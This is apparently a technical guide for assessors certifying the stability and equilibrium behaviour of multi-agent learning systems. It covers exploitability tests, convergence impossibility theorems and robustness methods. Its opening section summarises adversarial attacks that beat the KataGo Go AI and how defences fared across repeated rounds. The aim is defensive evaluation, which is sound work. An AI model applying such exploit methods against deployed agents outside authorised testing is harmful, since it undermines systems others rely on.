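| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
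| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| New program | Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All of these attackers used some form of the ring. Another attacker beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits in 91% of games with an unrelated trick. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

The defences made successful attacks take more computing to find and usually win less often, but none held up against an attacker trained against it. Learning to resist a known attacker took little computing, and over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much. An assessor should therefore require new attackers trained against the exact version submitted for approval, and should not accept a budget for them that is small compared with the developer's own.

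The newest KataGo network in these published attacks dates from May 2024. Volunteers have continued to train KataGo and announced a strong new large model in April 2026. The published win rates do not apply to that model, so its exploitability remains unknown. Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods that train a population of varied opponents or aim directly at a Nash equilibrium might find such weaknesses during training, but they did not test either approach.

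### Measuring the stability of learning

An exploitability test examines one saved joint policy. To test stability, an assessor has to let learning continue. The most direct test is to change the saved policies by a stated amount, resume learning with the settings used in service, and record how far the joint policy moves and whether it returns to the saved one. For neural networks, comparing action probabilities in a fixed set of situations is better than comparing weights, because networks with different weights can behave identically.

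An assessor can also look for patterns in the training record. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, model each learner separately instead of averaging over a population. If θ₁(h) stands for agent 1's parameters after h updates, then

θ₁(h+1) = g₁(θ₁(h), recent states and actions) + noise.

Agent 2 has its own rule g₂, and the two are linked because the states depend on both agents' actions. The noise covers exploration, chance events in the environment and random sampling during training. With noise the parameters never come completely to rest, so the study examines the region in which they end up, using four measures:

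- The spread is a single number calculated from the variances and covariances of the parameters after the early phase of training. A low value suggests a fixed point.
- The largest Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which two nearby training paths separate. It is negative if they converge, about zero in a cycle and positive in chaos.
- The correlation dimension describes the shape of the region. It is about 0 for a point, about 1 for a loop, and a fraction above 1 for a chaotic pattern.
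- A recurrence plot marks every pair of times at which the joint policy was nearly the same. A cycle appears as evenly spaced diagonal lines.

The Lyapunov exponent for the earlier pair of agents with the stable equilibrium at (0, 0) is ½ ln 0.85 ≈ −0.08. Their function V grows with the square of distance and falls by 15% per update, so distances shrink by about 8% per update.

The study used two-agent matrix games and Simple Spread, in which three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. The learners were tabular Q-learning, a policy-gradient method and independent deep Q-networks (IDQN), in which each agent trains its own neural network to score actions. These were the averages over eight random seeds:

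| Game | Spread | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | About 0 | 0.44 |
| Matching pennies | 2.35 | 0.039 | 1.15 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.55 | About 0 | 0.63 |
| Chicken | 0.12 | About 0 | 0.76 |
| Simple Spread | 0.96 | About 0 | 0.44 |

Matching pennies clearly differs from the rest, which fits the theory that learners tend to cycle in it. The other results are harder to interpret. Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe the Prisoner's Dilemma as a fixed point and Simple Spread as a noisy cycle, although both have a dimension of 0.44. They also interpret the positive exponent in matching pennies as cycling, although by their own definition it indicates chaos. An outward spiral could also produce a positive exponent. Gradient learners with a step size of 0.01 spiral outwards in matching pennies, and their exponent is +0.0008 even though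 their motion is perfectly regular. An assessor should agree on thresholds with the supplier before the test. The threshold for the spread has to be specific to each system, because the spread depends on the scale and number of the parameters.

The paper cites earlier work that identifies abrupt shifts in performance as a problem of multi-agent training, but does not measure them. It measures how the long-run pattern changes with the settings. In matching pennies, agents that gave more weight to future rewards cycled less. The final exploration rate, which is the share of random actions at the end of training, had a less regular effect. With no exploration left, the agents reportedly settled at a fixed point. A little exploration produced cycles, and more blurred them. A certificate based on such measurements therefore has to fix these settings, and the supplier should test values above and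 below the chosen ones.

The fixed point without exploration also shows why a stability test is not enough. Agents of this type always take their preferred action when they do not explore. If both agents' policies have stopped changing in matching pennies, one agent loses every round and could gain 2 points per round by choosing the other side of the coin. The pair would pass a stability test even though an exploitability test would detect this gain.

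### Agreement across random seeds

Many developers run training several times with different random seeds and take similar results as evidence of an equilibrium. For example, Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025) train several agents in a simulated stock market, *ABIDES-MARL*, and call the trained group "equilibrium-like" if independent seeds lead to similar market statistics and similar rewards for the agents.

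They state that this does not establish a Nash equilibrium, for three reasons. Their learning algorithm, PPO, improves a policy in small steps, so it can stop while a better policy exists. It searches only among policies that its network and training budget allow. It also learns only from situations that occur under the current joint policy, so it can miss a gain that depends on a rare situation.

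Their own results show how large the difference can be. One agent, the liquidity trader, has to buy 1,000 shares over 20 rounds as cheaply as possible. An informed trader knows what the share is really worth, and market makers set the prices. After training all the agents together, Cheridito and colleagues kept the other agents' policies fixed and compared the liquidity trader's learned policy with alternatives, including a newly trained policy and one that bought 50 shares in every round.

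The comparison covered twelve market conditions in which the other agents followed simple linear rules. In two, the jointly trained trader bought nothing. In the other ten, equal purchases always cost less than its policy, and the newly trained policy cost less in nine. The training reward usually includes a penalty for waiting that the cost figures leave out, but in some conditions this penalty is zero. In one of those, with an opening price of $7, the jointly trained trader paid about $14,100 for its order, while equal purchases cost about $12,200. The trader could therefore have saved about $1,900 by switching to that simple rule, regardless of how closely the seeds agreed.

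Equal purchases also beat the newly trained policy in ten of the twelve conditions, so that policy was a weak best responder. A tester who relied on training alone would have underestimated the possible gain in most cases. Simple hand-written policies take almost no effort to try, so every exploitability test should include some.

Cheridito and colleagues also compared their market with Albert Kyle's 1985 model, which has a known equilibrium. When the agents used linear rules, as in Kyle's solution, prices moved gradually towards the share's true value, which matches the model's prediction. When the agents used more flexible neural networks, prices often moved to the edge of the permitted range instead. Agreement with theory when agents are restricted to linear rules is therefore little evidence that more flexible agents will behave the same way.

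Training runs with different seeds can also agree because they share a weakness. Different teams trained KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo separately, and the cyclic attack works on all three. Disagreement between seeds does not prove instability either, because a game can have several stable equilibria. Agreement is good evidence that a result is reproducible, which is also necessary for a certificate. The spreads in the ABIDES-MARL cost tables cover 30 evaluation episodes, so they do not show how much the result varies between training runs.

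### Signs of a false pass

A weak best responder is the most common reason for a false pass. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the attackers of rounds five, six and eight did poorly, which made those versions of KataGo look robust. The final attacker beat all of those versions, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. Another attacker levelled off at a 4% win rate against the final version at 4,096 visits, after 1,401 GPU-days of computing, whereas the final attacker won 42% of games against the same version even when it used 16 times as much search. An assessor can check a tester's method by giving the tester an agent with a planted weakness and seeing whether their best responder finds it.

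An assessor who tests too few seeds can miss a failure that occurs in only some training runs. If eight runs all pass, the assessor can be 95% confident only that fewer than 31% of runs would fail.

Agents' policies can look constant throughout a test and still change long after it ends. In the earlier game with an unstable strict Nash equilibrium, learning with a step size of 0.01 increases any deviation along the unstable direction by 1% per update. A deviation of one millionth stays below 0.01 for the first 900 updates, so a graph of the policies would look flat, but it grows to about 1 by update 1,400. An assessor can find the problem faster by deliberately introducing a deviation of 0.1 in that direction, which doubles within 70 updates, than by waiting.

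Finally, a supplier may have tested average play instead of the policies in use. Suppose an agent in matching pennies swings between showing heads 10% and 90% of the time. Its average policy shows heads 50% of the time and has zero exploitability. But at either extreme, an opponent that knows the current policy can win 0.8 points per round. The assessor should ask for saved policies from many points late in training, test each of them, and use the worst result.

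## Why a guarantee for one game fails in another

A proof or test of learning applies to one game, and a small change to that game can reverse the result, as in rock–paper–scissors.

Suppose a large population of agents play the game against each other in random pairs. A win earns a, a loss costs b and a tie earns nothing. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the shares of agents that play rock, paper and scissors. Under replicator dynamics, a standard model of learning by imitation, the share of an action grows in proportion to how much more it earns than the average:

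dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Here rᵢ is the reward of action i and r̄ is the population's average reward. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so r₁ = ax₃ − bx₂, and the other two rewards follow the same pattern. The only Nash equilibrium is the centre, where each action's share is ⅓.

Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be small deviations from the centre, which add up to zero. They leave the average reward unchanged to a first approximation, so dy₁/dt = (ay₃ − by₂)/3, and likewise for the other two. Because the three equations have the same form, the solutions are rotations y = (1, ω, ω²), where ω = −½ ± (√3/2)i is a complex cube root of 1. Substituting gives the eigenvalues:

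λ = (aω² − bω)/3 = (b − a)/6 ∓ i√3(a + b)/6

The real part is (loss − win)/6, and its sign decides stability.

| Win | Loss | Real part | Deviation after one full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | −0.017 | 16% smaller |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 1 | 1.1 | +0.017 | 19% larger |

The reversal is not limited to the neighbourhood of the centre. Let P = x₁x₂x₃, which is largest at the centre. The logarithm of P changes at the rate

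½(a − b)[(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)²].

If a win earns more than a loss takes away, P rises until the population reaches the centre, from any starting point where all three actions are in use. If a loss takes away more than a win earns, P falls towards zero from any such point except the centre. The population then swings from nearly all rock to nearly all paper to nearly all scissors, and stays near each extreme longer than it stayed near the previous one.

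An exploitability test would not distinguish the two games, because exploitability at the centre is zero in both. A certificate for the first game therefore needs a margin. The certificate holds only while the win is larger than the loss, and the difference is 0.1. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, an assessor has to measure about 770 wins and 770 losses before a 95% confidence interval for that difference excludes zero.

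The number of separate learners matters as much as the payoffs. If two populations learn separately and play only against each other, the eigenvalues are those above and their negatives. With a win worth 1.1 and a loss worth −1, deviations still die out when both populations shift the same way, but grow when they shift in opposite directions. With two populations, the centre is therefore unstable whenever wins and losses differ in size. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that separate replicator learners have this problem in every finite game. When all agents mix all their actions, the eigenvalues add up to zero, as in So and Ma's study.

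### Learners that do not know each other's rewards

Changing the learning rule does not remove the problem if agents know only their own rewards. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule uncoupled if an agent's update may depend on its own reward function and everyone's current policies, but not on the other agents' reward functions. Gradient learning and replicator dynamics are uncoupled. They prove that no uncoupled rule converges to the Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

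The proof uses a game by James Jordan in which three agents each choose heads or tails. Agent 1 earns one point if its choice differs from agent 2's, agent 2 if its choice differs from agent 3's, and agent 3 if its choice differs from agent 1's. In the only Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses heads half the time.

Suppose an uncoupled rule converges in this game and in all games close to it. If only agent 3's reward changes, so that one of its two winning combinations gives 1.083 instead of 1, agent 3 will keep mixing only if both its actions have the same expected reward. This requires agent 1 to choose heads 52% of the time. The equilibrium moves from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.52, 0.5, 0.5), so the rule must keep agent 1's strategy fixed at the new point. But agent 1's updates do not depend on agent 3's reward, so its strategy must also stay fixed at that point in the original game, where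 the point is not an equilibrium.

The same argument applies to every value close to 0.5 and to each agent. If one agent deviates alone, its own update does not push it back, so the diagonal of the Jacobian is zero and the eigenvalues sum to zero. Hart and Mas-Colell show that at least one eigenvalue must then have a positive real part unless the Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue, and the assumed stability also rules out a zero eigenvalue. For gradient learners, the eigenvalues are −2 and 1 ± 1.73i, so the agents spiral away from the equilibrium.

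In a second example, two agents each choose a point in a disc, and near the centre each agent's best reply is twice the other's position. The only equilibrium, which is strict, is for both to choose the centre. An uncoupled agent has to move towards its best reply, because in some nearby game the other agent has good reason to stay where it is. When both agents do this, each aims for a point twice as far from the centre as the other, so both move away from it. As in the earlier example of an unstable strict equilibrium, strictness does not ensure stability because the actions form a continuum.

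The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that use no memory of earlier policies. It concerns whole families of games, so it does not rule out a proof for one known game. Hart and Mas-Colell list several families in which uncoupled rules do converge, including two-player zero-sum games and potential games.

Adding randomness to the rules only partly removes the obstacle. Some of the random rules that Hart and Mas-Colell study in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006) reach approximate equilibria. But *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) describes a related impossibility result for simple rules, in which agents react only to the latest round and their own rewards. No such rule reaches a pure equilibrium (one in which no agent randomises) in every game that has one, even when games with ties are excluded.

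An agent already playing its best reply cannot tell whether the other agents are doing the same. If they are, the group is at an equilibrium and the agent must not change its action, so an agent playing its best reply must always keep playing it. Some games contain a cycle of joint actions in which exactly one agent at a time is not playing its best reply. Agents that enter such a cycle repeat it forever and never reach the equilibrium elsewhere in the game.

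### Learners with memory

Memory can make a mixed equilibrium stable, but the learner must suit the game. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2023) give learners extra internal variables that process past payoffs. An anticipating learner, for example, estimates how fast its payoffs are changing and reacts to the payoffs it expects a moment later. For any isolated equilibrium in which every agent plays all its actions with positive probability, some uncoupled learners with memory converge to it from nearby starting points. The 2023 proof covers games made of pairwise interactions, and the 2025 paper extends it to general finite games under a mild regularity condition.

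In Jordan's game, the equilibrium can be stabilized by having agent 1 anticipate while the others use ordinary gradient learning. Multiplying agent 1's reward by a positive number μ changes neither its preferences nor the equilibrium. But Toonsi and Shamma prove that for any linear memory rule that stabilizes the equilibrium at μ = 1, some other positive μ makes the equilibrium unstable.

With the settings from their simulation, the eigenvalues s solve

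s⁵ + 51s⁴ + 50s³ + μ(251s² + 51s + 50) = 0.

All five have negative real parts only if μ lies between about 0.25 and 8.1. A programmer who changed agent 1's reward from euros to cents would set μ to 100 and destabilise the group. The simulations fit this range. When the researchers also rewarded agents for matching, which weakens the interaction just as a smaller μ does, learning still converged for rewards equivalent to μ = 0.45 but not for those equivalent to μ = 0.016.

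The guarantee still holds if the payoffs change slightly. The theorem establishes only that some tolerance exists, so a supplier has to calculate its size for the specific game, as above.

Tailoring a learner to one equilibrium can also make it behave badly elsewhere. In a coordination game with two agents and two actions, only learners that are unstable on their own can make the mixed equilibrium stable. If the other agent stops changing its strategy, such a learner may fail to find its best reply. This matters for certification because an operator might freeze one agent after a fault and expect the other to adapt.

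The 2025 paper shows that whether a learning rule is stable can depend on which agents affect each other, even when every agent keeps the same reward table. Four agents play one of two games. In the first, a cycle, agent 1's reward depends on agent 2, agent 2's on agent 3, agent 3's on agent 4, and agent 4's on agent 1. In the second, agents 1 and 4 affect each other's rewards, as do agents 2 and 3. For a class of reward tables with an even number of actions, Toonsi and Shamma prove that no learning rule of a very general type, with or without memory, can be stable at the mixed equilibrium in both games.

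Stability requires the determinant of the Jacobian, which is the product of its eigenvalues, to be positive for an even number of variables and negative for an odd number. Near the mixed equilibrium, this determinant is the product of one factor that depends only on the learners and another that depends only on the game. Rewiring the cycle into pairs reverses the sign of the game's factor and leaves the learners' factor unchanged, so the determinant cannot have the required sign in both games.

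### Rules that know the whole game

Agents might avoid these limits if a central computer knew every reward function and told them how to move. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, show that even this can fail, under a demanding definition of convergence. They study a game with two agents and three actions each, whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop with six corners:

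| Agent 1's action | Agent 2's action | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

Between neighbouring corners, one agent mixes two actions while the other keeps to one. The last corner connects back to the first.

The definition of convergence uses chain-recurrent points, which are points the process can return to with the help of arbitrarily small jumps along the way, such as rounding errors. Resting points and cycles are chain recurrent. By the theorem, no continuous, deterministic rule without memory has exactly the Nash equilibria of this game as its chain-recurrent points.

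The proof compares the space of all joint policies, which is solid, with the loop of equilibria, which has a hole in the middle. If learning carried every joint policy to the loop in the required way, it would continuously shrink a solid object onto a ring. This is impossible for the same reason that a rubber sheet can't be pulled onto its own rim without tearing. Some joint policies must therefore never reach the loop. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, which records the holes in a set that attracts or repels a process.

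The theorem is less restrictive for a safety certificate than it appears. An assessor would usually prefer learning to reach one known safe equilibrium, and does not need it to treat all the equilibria alike. A rule that moved every joint policy straight towards the first corner, where both agents earn 1, would reach such an equilibrium. The game also depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost no game has.

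A second theorem by Milionis and colleagues partly addresses the point about ties. It replaces the Nash equilibria with all ε-Nash equilibria, for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. The impossibility then also holds for nearby games without exact ties. But this version still requires every approximate equilibrium to be chain recurrent, which a certificate would rarely need.

### Questions that take too long to answer

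In games without ties, rules that converge to Nash equilibria exist, but following them may take too much computation. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) examines the rule that picks one equilibrium and moves every joint policy straight towards it. Using this rule requires first finding an equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete even for two agents, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in a large class called PPAD. No known method finds an equilibrium in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

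Biggar and colleagues show that no method of computing the direction of movement avoids this computational difficulty. Given the direction at a single point, one can extend it into a line and search that line for an equilibrium in polynomial time, so any fast method of computing one step would also make it fast to find the equilibrium.

They conjecture that if a rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game and each of its steps is quick to compute, then all PPAD problems have fast solutions. The conjecture is open, partly because such a rule might need exponentially many steps. They prove a weaker result for rules with a Lyapunov function. If both the steps and the function were quick to compute for every game, PPAD would equal CLS, a class most researchers believe is smaller. A supplier is therefore unlikely to find one quickly computable Lyapunov function that covers all games, though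 particular games and classes of games have their own.

Several questions that an assessor might ask about a two-player game are also hard in the worst case:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is this joint policy a Nash equilibrium? | Polynomial time |
| What is one Nash equilibrium? | PPAD-complete |
| Is there more than one Nash equilibrium? | NP-hard |
| Is there an equilibrium in which an agent uses a certain action with a given probability? | NP-hard |
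| Does the game have the kind of ties that some theorems exclude? | NP-hard |

NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The table suggests that the supplier should find the equilibrium and submit it to the assessor, because checking an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. If a theorem requires a unique equilibrium, the supplier should also submit a proof of uniqueness.

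Markov games are harder still. Trained neural networks usually use stationary policies, which depend only on the present state and not on how much time has passed. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved in 2022 that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with just two agents who take turns. Finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is at least as hard, because every stationary Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

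These results describe how the work grows in the worst case, so small games can still be tractable. The four traffic lights have 28,561 joint settings. Once the supplier has simulated the rewards for all of them, finding every equilibrium in which each light keeps one fixed setting takes about 1.4 million comparisons, which a laptop can do in seconds.

### A question no general method can answer

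No amount of computing power is enough to predict the outcome of learning in every game. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves that replicator dynamics can simulate any computer program. The payoffs and starting policies encode the program and its input, and the changes in the policies carry out the computation.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. The same limit therefore applies to deciding whether learning will reach a given set of joint policies, including whether it will converge to an equilibrium.

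For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians do not know whether such a number exists. In some game, the learning dynamics reach a certain region only if this program stops, so predicting the outcome would settle the question. Watching the agents for a long time would not help, because they might enter the region at the next step.

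The theorem rules out a tool that accepts any game and always returns a correct yes or no. It still allows a tool that sometimes returns "unknown", and proofs about particular games. For instance, if learning starts in a trapping region that contains no unsafe policies, one can prove that it stays safe without predicting where in the region it will go.

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but software rounds. A deterministic learner with four 64-bit numbers has at most 2²⁵⁶ possible states, so it must eventually repeat one. In principle, an assessor could simulate it until then, but that could take up to about 10⁷⁷ steps, far more than any computer could run.

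### Convergence in randomly drawn games

The impossibility proofs use specially built games, so they do not show how often learning fails. Researchers have studied this by drawing payoffs at random. Giannou and colleagues proved that only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under regularised learning. In a random game without ties, the strict equilibria are exactly the pure ones, so a game with no pure equilibrium has no Nash equilibrium that can attract regularised learners. The share of games with no pure equilibrium is therefore a minimum for the failure rate.

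This is the share of two-agent games with no pure equilibrium:

| Actions per agent | Identical rewards | Independent rewards | Opposed rewards (zero-sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 12.5% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 21% | 70% |
| 5 | 0% | 28% | 96% |
| 10 | 0% | 33% | 99.99% |

When agents have identical rewards, the joint action that earns the most is always a pure equilibrium. When their rewards are drawn independently, some games have no pure equilibrium, and the share of such games rises toward 37% as the number of actions or agents grows. With two actions each, the share is 12.5% for two agents, 23% for three and 30% for four. Agents may fail to settle more often than this, because they can cycle even when a pure equilibrium exists. Agents that keep exploring may fail less often, since they can settle on a mixed quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

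In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated learning in randomly generated two-player games with many actions. Depending on the conditions, the agents converged to fixed points, followed regular cycles or behaved chaotically. The chaos could involve so many dimensions that the policies changed almost at random, making long-term prediction practically impossible.

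The problem gets worse with more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) calculated which settings of a learning rule lead to a stable fixed point when each player has a very large number of actions. The range of these settings shrinks to zero as the number of players goes to infinity.

Small games are not always safe either. In continuous time, two learners with two actions each and no memory cannot behave chaotically, because their policies move in a flat square where paths cannot cross. But discrete updates can jump across a path, and *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos even in games this small.

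Assessors should use these shares to decide how much evidence to demand, not as failure rates for engineered systems. Engineers do not draw rewards at random, and a group of robots with a shared reward belongs in the first column of the table. But a supplier whose system has many competing agents and many actions should have to show why its game is an exception.

### Changes that can void a certificate

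Adding an agent can remove every stable equilibrium. Suppose four radio transmitters stand in a ring, and each tries to avoid the channel of the next one. With two channels, they can settle into an alternating pattern in which none gains by switching. If a fifth transmitter joins, they can no longer alternate. Two neighbours always share a channel and one of them gains by switching, so the group has no pure equilibrium. The certificate for the original four no longer describes the system, even though those four have not changed. A sixth transmitter would make alternation possible again, so the certificate has to state the exact number of agents here, not just a maximum.

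A retrained rival can have the same effect if its owner gives it a different reward. In Jordan's game, changing agent 3's reward changed agent 1's equilibrium policy but not agent 3's own. A supplier might find that its retrained agent behaves as before and conclude that nothing has changed, even though a neighbouring agent's certified policy is no longer an equilibrium policy. Contracts should therefore require owners to announce changes to rewards as well as changes in behaviour. They should also require owners to announce how fast their agents learn, since a faster learner can destabilise an equilibrium even if the rewards stay the same.

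Changing the units of an agent's reward, for example from euros to cents, can make a guarantee inapplicable even though the change looks harmless. For Q-learning agents, multiplying all rewards by 100 has the same effect on the equilibrium as dividing the exploration rate by 100. An exploration rate that satisfied the network Q-learning theorem could then fall far below the threshold. The certificate should therefore fix the reward units and any automatic rescaling in the training software.

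A different simulator gives different reward estimates, which may change the game. Suppose one simulator estimates a win in rock-paper-scissors at 1.1 and a loss at 1, while another estimates them at 1 and 1.1. Each estimate differs by about 10%, but the two simulators lead to opposite predictions about stability. If each payoff can be off by up to e, the first simulator's result is safe only if e is less than 0.05. For a larger system, the supplier can repeat the stability calculation over the full range of plausible rewards and report the worst eigenvalue.

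A physical change can alter the game even when the software stays the same. If a city reverses a one-way street between two of the four junctions, the cars released by one light reach a different neighbour. Each light keeps its reward function and learning rule, but the lights affect one another differently, so a convergence proof for the old street plan no longer applies.

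## Extending a guarantee to a family of games

If a proof covers exactly one game, the supplier has to repeat it after every change to the streets, the fleet or the rewards. A proof for a whole family of games still holds if the changed game belongs to the family. There are five ways to obtain such a guarantee:

| Method | What it covers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff margin | Games whose payoffs differ by less than half the margin | Needs a strict equilibrium, and the safe starting region may shrink |
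| Structural class | Every game in the class, often with any number of agents | The agents may have to explore so much that they perform badly |
| Different equilibrium | Any payoffs | The equilibrium may be far from Nash, and unsafe |
| Reused certificate | More agents or new surroundings with the same local structure | Someone has to verify the certificate for every local situation |
| Statistical evidence | Games and partners like those in the sample, on average | Says little about the worst case |

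### Payoff margins

Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor. Each keeps left or right, and each earns 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they meet head-on. "Both keep left" is a strict equilibrium because a robot that switches alone loses 1. The margin g, the smallest loss from switching alone, is therefore 1.

If every payoff can change by up to e, then in the worst case keeping left earns 1 − e and switching earns e, so keeping left is still better if e is below ½. By the same reasoning, any strict equilibrium remains strict when payoffs change by less than g/2. By Giannou and colleagues' theorem on regularised learning, the equilibrium is then asymptotically stable in every game within that range.

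Measuring the margin requires few joint settings because it depends only on the equilibrium and on deviations by one agent. For the four traffic lights, that means 49 of the 28,561 joint settings. But the margin is small when neighbouring actions perform almost equally well. If a green time of 30 seconds saves a light only 10 vehicle-seconds compared with 31 seconds, the supplier can tolerate only payoff changes below 5, however badly 24 seconds would perform. Measurement errors also reduce the changes that can be tolerated later. In the corridor, an error of up to 0.2 leaves room for later changes of less than 0.3.

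In a Markov game, the supplier has to compare the margin with changes in long-run reward. If agents discount rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, a change of 0.001 in every step's reward can add up to 0.1.

Payoff changes can shrink the equilibrium's basin of attraction without removing the equilibrium. If the other robot keeps left with probability q, keeping left earns q and keeping right earns 1 − q, so learning favours left whenever q is above ½. If each payoff can change by up to e, left's advantage can fall from 2q − 1 to 2q − 1 − 2e, and learning is certain to favour left only when q is above ½ + e. At e = 0.4 this limit is 0.9, so a certificate which assumes that both robots start with a 90% probability of keeping left no longer guarantees that they will learn to do so.

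A margin can also preserve a guarantee when a new agent with limited influence joins. If a third robot can raise or lower the first two robots' payoffs by at most 0.3, the first two still do best by keeping left together, whatever the third does. The third robot's own behaviour needs separate evidence.

Mixed equilibria are never strict and so have no margin. A supplier whose game has only mixed equilibria needs another method.

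### Passivity and limits on neighbours

Engineers call a component passive if its stored energy never grows faster than energy flows in through its connections. Springs and shock absorbers are passive, and so is any machine built by connecting them. In 2013, Michael Fox and Jeff Shamma applied this idea to learning in games. They treated the learning rule as a component that turns rewards into policies, and the game as another that turns policies into rewards. An engineer can certify each component separately and then check that the combined energy falls.

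For Q-learning agents, the "energy" of agent k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its equilibrium policy xₖ* and its present policy xₖ. In continuous time it changes at a rate of at most

(xₖ − xₖ*) · (rₖ − rₖ*) − Tₖ|xₖ − xₖ*|²,

where rₖ lists the present rewards of agent k's actions, rₖ* lists their rewards at equilibrium, and Tₖ is the exploration rate. The first term is energy from the game, and the second is energy lost through exploration. This bound holds for any game, so the supplier of one agent can certify it without knowing the other agents.

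The person who analyses the game has to bound the first term. In a network game, a link between agents k and l adds at most σ|xₖ − xₖ*||xₗ − xₗ*|, where σ is the intensity of identical interests from the earlier network theorem. That is never more than ½σ(|xₖ − xₖ*|² + |xₗ − xₗ*|²), so each agent accounts for half of every link it has. If agent k has dₖ neighbours, total energy falls whenever the agents are away from equilibrium, provided that

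Tₖ > ½σdₖ for every agent k.

If σ = 0.2 and each agent has at most four neighbours, any exploration rate above 0.4 is enough, whether there are ten agents or ten thousand. When a new agent joins, only that agent and its neighbours need to be checked.

The earlier theorem used the largest number of neighbours of any agent, whereas this condition lets agents with few neighbours explore less. In the star network of 15 agents playing the Shapley game, the hub still needs an exploration rate above 14, but the other 14 agents need only rates above 1. In simulations of 200 agents in five communities, Leonte and colleagues similarly found that communities with fewer internal links settled at lower exploration rates, and they suggest setting a different rate for each community. Sparser networks also tended to converge more easily in a game where every link had different payoffs.

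Like the earlier theorem, the energy argument assumes continuous time and can require so much exploration that behaviour becomes nearly random. A delay between an action and its reward can also add energy that the argument does not account for.

### Risk-averse equilibria

A supplier can also obtain convergence in every game by changing what the agents aim for. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, use the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE). Each agent prepares for an imagined opponent who plays worse for it than the real one does. Agent i chooses its policy πᵢ to maximise

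min over p of [ πᵢ · Rᵢp + D(p, π₋ᵢ)/τᵢ ] − εᵢν(πᵢ).

Rᵢ is agent i's reward table, π₋ᵢ is the real opponent's policy and p is the imagined opponent's. D measures how far p is from π₋ᵢ. A larger risk aversion τᵢ allows p to differ more from π₋ᵢ. The last term penalises predictable behaviour, and εᵢ works like the exploration rate. An RQE is a joint policy where neither agent can improve this objective by changing only its own policy.

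For two suitable choices of D and ν, the equilibrium is unique if

16ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1.

For two identical agents, this means ε times τ must exceed ¼, so at ε = 0.2, τ must exceed 1.25. This threshold does not depend on the payoffs, because each agent and its imagined opponent play a zero-sum game and their payoff terms cancel in the monotonicity condition, as in matching pennies. Changing one agent's reward from euros to cents therefore cannot destroy uniqueness. It can still disrupt learning, because the proof requires smaller steps when payoffs are steeper.

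Zhang and Mazumdar also bound how far the equilibrium moves when payoffs change. When each player has two actions, ε = 0.2 and τ = 5, their formulas show that it moves by at most about 75 times the largest payoff change. A change of 0.001 therefore moves the joint policy by at most 0.075. For a change of 0.03, the bound is uninformative because it is larger than the distance between any two joint policies.

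In Markov games, the method uses an actor-critic algorithm, in which the actor is a policy and the critic is an estimate of long-run rewards. Each round has four steps:

1. Every agent improves its policy against its imagined opponent.
2. Every imagined opponent moves to hurt its agent, while the distance penalty pulls it back towards the real opponent's policy.
3. The real agents act and record their rewards.
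4. Every critic moves slightly towards the new reward estimates.

The actors here learn much faster than the critics, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The policies therefore stay close to the equilibrium for the critics' current estimates, and each critic update reduces the remaining error. The expected squared error goes to zero if the step sizes shrink, but with constant step sizes it falls only to a level proportional to the critic's step size, and a certificate would have to state that level.

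The proof covers two agents with finitely many states and actions, and it requires them to keep visiting every state. It also limits the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to an immediate one. For the values above, with critic estimates that span a range of 1, the printed formula allows a discount factor of at most about 0.05. The formula appears to divide by τ once too often, and correcting this lowers the limit to about 0.01. Most practical agents use factors above 0.9. Each agent also has to know its opponent's policy, which competing companies may refuse to disclose.

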